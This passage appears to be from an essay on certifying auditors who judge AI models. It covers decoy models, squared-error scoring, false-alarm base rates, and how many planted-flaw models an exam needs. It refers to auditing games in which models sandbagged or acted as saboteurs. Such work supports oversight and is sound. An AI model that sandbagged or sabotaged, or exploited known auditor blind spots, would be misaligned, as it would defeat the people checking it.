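Some of the sound models should look suspicious. In the sandbagging game, a harmless habit of using double negatives contributed to a false accusation. Only decoys like this can show whether a candidate is prone to that mistake. The number of flawed models should vary between sittings, and candidates should not know how many there are.

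For each model, a candidate would give a verdict, name the suspected flaw and describe the evidence for it. Examiners could then distinguish a candidate who didn't notice that a network relies on chest drains from one who noticed but thought it acceptable. The first needs training in the tools, and the second needs medical knowledge or a colleague who has it.

A few test cases should be impossible to answer from the material provided. For example, a candidate might be asked whether a network relies on hospital tags in X-rays, but be shown only heatmaps of X-rays without a tag. The best response is to say that these can't answer the question and ask for images with the tag. METR's reviewers did something similar when they wrote that the evidence was inadequate. An exam that forces a yes or no would discourage such responses.

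Candidates should also state how sure they are, under a scoring rule that does not reward exaggeration. The rule in the sandbagging game probably led the auditors to overstate their suspicions. A simple alternative is to penalize the square of the error. If a candidate gives a probability *p* that the model is flawed, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it is flawed and *p*² if it is sound.

Under a squared-error penalty, candidates always minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a candidate believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 95% to sound decisive raises it to 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27.

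An exam for doctors who use a model's output could consist of single predictions, which take minutes rather than hours to judge. It would need to include many wrong predictions, and candidates would also have to judge similar cases without AI. Otherwise, as the study of tutors and laypeople showed, examiners could not tell overreliance from ordinary mistakes. A hospital or company that uses mixed teams could have each team take the exam together.

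### Why false alarms matter so much

Even a reader who does well in an examination can flag more sound models than flawed ones at work, where flawed models may be rare. Suppose that 5% of models are flawed and that the reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 models, the reader flags 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, are flawed.

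If half of the models in an examination were flawed, the same reader would look far better. Out of 1,000 models, they would flag 400 flawed ones and 50 sound ones, so 89% of their flags would be correct. A certificate should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that an employer can combine them with an estimate of how common flaws are in the models it receives.

The two rates do not matter equally. If the reader never missed a flaw, the share of flagged models that are flawed would rise only from 30% to 34%. If the reader still missed one flaw in five but cut false alarms to 2%, the share would rise to 68%. (An organisation that cares mostly about missed flaws, because one could be catastrophic, may still prefer the reader with the higher hit rate and pay for the extra investigations.)

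A second reader helps if the two make their mistakes independently. With the original rates, both would flag 32 of the 50 flawed models and 9.5 of the 950 sound ones, so 77% of the models flagged by both would be flawed. But requiring both to flag a model would let 18 flawed models through instead of 10. And readers with the same training, or two AI agents built on the same model, will often make the same mistakes.

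### How many models it takes

Bowman judged all five models correctly in the sabotage game, in which three were saboteurs, but guessing could also produce that result. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right 1 time in 32. Someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would have a 1 in 10 chance of guessing correctly, because there are only ten ways to choose three models from five. Candidates should therefore not be told how many saboteurs there are.

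Ruling out luck is also a low standard. An employer wants to know the reader's hit rate, and three attempts are too few to estimate it well. A reader whose true hit rate is *h* gets all three with probability *h*³, which is 5% when *h* is about 0.37. By the usual one-sided 95% standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a hit rate as low as 37%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain. By the same standard, a reader who correctly clears both of two sound models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

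By the same reasoning, a convincing examination would take 86 hours, at two hours per model as in the sabotage game. To establish a hit rate of at least 80%, a candidate would have to catch 14 flawed models out of 14, because someone with a lower hit rate would do so less than 5% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). To establish a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, they would also have to clear 29 sound models out of 29.

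Such a strict examination would also fail many good readers. A reader with a true hit rate of 95% would catch all 14 flawed models only 49% of the time. If the examiners used 22 flawed models and allowed one miss, the standard of proof would be about the same and this reader would pass 70% of the time, but the examination would take 16 hours longer.

Few individual auditors could spend that long on a test. An organisation such as METR could divide the models among its staff and receive a group certificate, though this would hide differences between its members. The length hardly matters for AI agents, which can audit thousands of models. But a developer may replace an agent's underlying model within months, and the old score may not apply to the new one.

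A radiologist could judge 40 wrong predictions and 40 right ones in about a day, so a test of this size is practical for doctors. If the radiologist rejected 32 of the wrong ones, their true rate of rejecting wrong predictions would probably be between about 65% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a careful reader from one who accepts almost everything.

### Whether artificial flaws are a fair test

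One objection is that candidates would learn to find the kind of flaw that examiners plant. Planted behaviours can leave traces that natural ones do not. Exam-preparation courses would soon teach candidates to spot those traces, and a certificate might then show little more than familiarity with the examiners' habits.

The test should include some flaws that nobody planted, such as the pneumonia networks' reliance on the hospital and Gemma's mistake about random numbers. In both cases, an experiment provides the correct answer against which candidates can be graded. Examiners would need examples that candidates have not already read about, which rules out these two.

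Examiners could measure how much it matters that the flaws are planted. They would plant the same flaw in several ways and keep one of the methods out of all practice material. A candidate who relies on traces familiar from practice will do much worse on the models made with that method. The score of a candidate who changes one input at a time and watches the output should drop less.

An employer may learn more from a candidate's failure than from a pass. A reader who can't find a hospital tag in a model built to depend on it is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut in a commercial product, but one who finds the tag may still miss the subtler shortcut. Hospitals and companies could therefore use the examination to exclude people, and still look at a candidate's past work before trusting them with an important verdict.

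Only experience can show whether test scores predict how well people judge models at work. Examiners could keep each candidate's scores and compare them with the flaws later found in models the candidate had approved. That would take years and would miss any flaw that nobody discovers. In the meantime, a certificate could at least list the kinds of model, tool and flaw on which the holder was tested, so that nobody takes a pass on chest X-ray models as proof of skill with language models.
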